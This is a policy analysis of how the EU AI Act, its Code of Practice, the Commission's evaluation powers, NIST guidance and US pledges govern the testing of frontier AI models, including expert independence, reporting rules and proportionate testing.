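Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information".

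The case may depend on whether the Act covers tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such research. If it doesn't, a company could run a dangerous evaluation on an unreleased model without breaking the Act. Signatories of the Code have agreed to manage risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, but the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act.

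### The Commission's own access to models

Under *Article 92*, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, rather than rely on developers' tests. The article mentions access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which left it open to dispute how much a developer had to provide.

The European Commission published draft rules to settle this in March 2026 and adopted them on 20 July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation, also called the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, has been in force since 10 August. The Commission can now ask for a model's parameters, the computers that host it, the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". It can also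 make the developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. If it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The Commission's access rights are stronger than any that an embedded evaluator has announced. METR and Transluce negotiated their access with the companies, whereas a company that refuses the Commission access risks a fine.

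The rules on the experts' independence are looser. When it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. Comparable EU bodies look back further, as Uuk (2026) notes in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for a drug company within the past three years, and the food safety agency requires experts to declare their interests from the past five years.

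The Institute also criticized the draft for not requiring experts to declare conflicts of interest, and the Commission added this requirement to the final text. It didn't adopt several of the Institute's other suggestions, including a rule matching the length of an evaluation to the model's complexity and risk, and a duty to publish a summary of the findings. Without that duty, the Commission could get better evidence than any outside evaluator has had but tell the public less than METR does.

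Under the 12-month rule, the Commission also has to take into account embedded evaluators' agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic, even though these evaluators have the most recent experience inside a frontier developer. It doesn't have to reject them, but if it routinely did, it would lose most of the people who know how to do the work. The Institute proposes ignoring past ties until August 2028, while the field is small, and applying strict limits after that. Current ties would still disqualify an expert, and for 12 months after an appointment the expert couldn't take a job with a developer. The restriction on later jobs seems the most valuable part, because it removes a reason to please a future employer without excluding anyone with experience.

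The AI Office plans an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access evaluators should have, what they should be free to publish, and on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report. If the Office adopts answers to these questions, terms that companies now set privately could become part of what counts as state of the art under the Act.

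### Guidance and pledges outside EU law

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is guidance from a US standards agency that doesn't regulate AI companies, and developers face no penalty for ignoring it. NIST issued it as an initial public draft and took comments until March 2026. It covers how to choose aims and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyze and report the results. Because it is about benchmarks, it has little bearing on uplift studies or on the independence of whoever runs the test.

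The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has no legal force either, although government bodies wrote it. It could still affect how officials apply the law, because Article 55 refers to the "state of the art" without defining it and the EU belongs to the Network. If a developer tuned its prompts on the same questions it used for its results, the AI Office could cite the guide, which describes this as a common and consequential mistake. The developer could argue in response that its method was just as good.

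The Code mentions the Network under its former name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Signatories must consider information from the Network when they identify risks, if the AI Office has endorsed it for that purpose. The passage doesn't make the Network's testing methods compulsory.

OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations, from May 2026, is one company's advice to people who test its models and others'. It sensibly recommends that every report state the claim the test was designed to support. If OpenAI restricted access so much that a test could no longer support its claim, the evaluator's only remedy would be to point to this advice.

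In the United States, the main commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

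The companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone settles the standards. This is unfortunate because checking whether a company followed its own procedures takes different skills from checking whether a dangerous-capability test was sound. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would break a public promise but not a law.

Congress may go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members have made three major proposals that would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December.

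| Instrument | Clear claim | Elicitation | Reproducibility | Independence | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required for adversarial testing |
| Code of Practice (signatories only) | Required | Required | Required | Required, with two exemptions | Required, mostly to the AI Office |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Absent | Recommended |
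| The Network's guide | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Absent | Recommended |
| White House Accord | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Outside auditors pledged | Not settled |

The only binding law in the table mentions almost none of the five criteria. The Commission could interpret "state of the art" to include several of them, but a developer could challenge that interpretation in court. The Code covers all five in substance, but signatories publish only summaries of the full reports they send to the AI Office, and only where publication is needed to reduce risk.

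### Detailed rules or general ones

Earlier drafts of the Code attached performance indicators to its commitments, which would have given officials specific things to check. The drafters later removed them, leaving only commitments and measures in the final text. Companies had objected to the burden and scope of the drafts. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected even to the slimmer final version, saying in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

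There is a good scientific argument against detailed rules as well as a commercial one. Suppose that in early 2025 the EU had required cyber tests to allow exactly 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which would have looked generous at the time. AISI's later tests showed that such a cap can hide much of what a newer model can do, so a developer could have obeyed the rule and still badly underestimated its model. A rule that set the temperature to zero for reproducibility could have done similar damage.

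Developers can also satisfy a detailed rule in a way that makes the test worse. For example, a rule requiring at least 1,000 questions per benchmark is easy to check and has a sound statistical basis, but it would favour cheap multiple-choice questions over 50 expert-written tasks that each take days. The 50 tasks are probably much better evidence when the aim is to show that a model poses a serious risk.

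It is hard to prove that anyone has broken a general rule. A developer could run its 200 questions once, report 80% with no margin of error, and call that rigorous. The AI Office would have to show that it wasn't, perhaps against a company with more evaluation staff than the Office has. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the EU's evaluation unit as 36 people.

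The civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain see this lack of capacity as the main weakness. In an open letter summarised in Uuk's newsletter, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including evaluation results, and to use all its powers, from running its own evaluations to imposing fines and removing models from the market.

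Much of the dispute goes away if detailed rules cover what developers disclose and general rules cover how they test. Requiring developers to report the token budget, and the score at several budgets, makes sense whether the budget is 2 million tokens or 2 billion. So does requiring them to report the number of questions, the margin of error, the number of attempts, the terms offered to outside evaluators and the settings they tried and rejected. Officials can check in an afternoon whether a report contains this information, and a specialist would need it to judge whether the test met the general standard of rigour.

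Documentation alone wouldn't be enough, since a developer can fully document a bad test. Someone still has to decide what good practice is and update that decision as models change. The AI Office's scoring system for evaluators is promising because the Office can revise it without amending the Act or the Code. Companies could fairly complain that they can't plan for a standard that changes every few months. The Office could address this by dating each version and judging a test by the version in force when the test began.

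### Which models need the fullest tests

Full testing under Appendix 3 is expensive. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If a team of five spent 20 business days on each, the work would take 400 person-days, or nearly two years of one person's time, before any outside evaluator started. If the teams worked in parallel, the release might be delayed by only four weeks. The work would be a negligible burden for a company with thousands of staff but a noticeable one for a start-up with 30. An uplift study on the scale of the eight-week laboratory trial costs far more.

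Evaluators are also scarce, and testing a model far behind the leaders leaves them less time for more dangerous ones. This is probably the best argument for reserving the most thorough tests for some models, and it applies even if companies can easily afford to test them all.

The Code says scrutiny should be "proportionate to the risks". It lets developers reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate and use less intensive tests during development. It also says small and medium-sized companies should be able to comply in simpler ways, such as through exemptions from some reporting duties. Small companies that struggle to arrange an outside evaluation can ask the AI Office for help.

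Company size is a poor guide to how much testing a model needs. A small company can release a highly capable model, and the company's size doesn't make that model any less useful to attackers. It makes more sense to spare small companies paperwork, or to pay for their tests, than to let them test less. The exemption for "similarly safe" models is better in principle because it depends on the model, but it favours established developers. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own older models to use them as references. A company with no older models would need the same information about another developer's model, including its parameters, which the developer of a closed model is unlikely to share with a rival.

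Which models get a full evaluation also depends on the quick screening tests that come first. If a screening benchmark wrongly clears one in ten dangerous models, those models won't get the full evaluation, however thorough it is. Developers therefore need to try hard to elicit a model's full capabilities even in screening tests, and to set the trigger for full testing well below the capability level that worries them.

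Mistakes are harder to correct for open-weight models. If a reference model turns out to be less safe than the developer thought, the Code gives the developer six months to find another reference or complete the tests it skipped. The developer of a closed model can restrict access in the meantime, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people will already have. There is therefore a strong case for running the full tests on an open-weight model before release, even when it looks no more capable than an older one.
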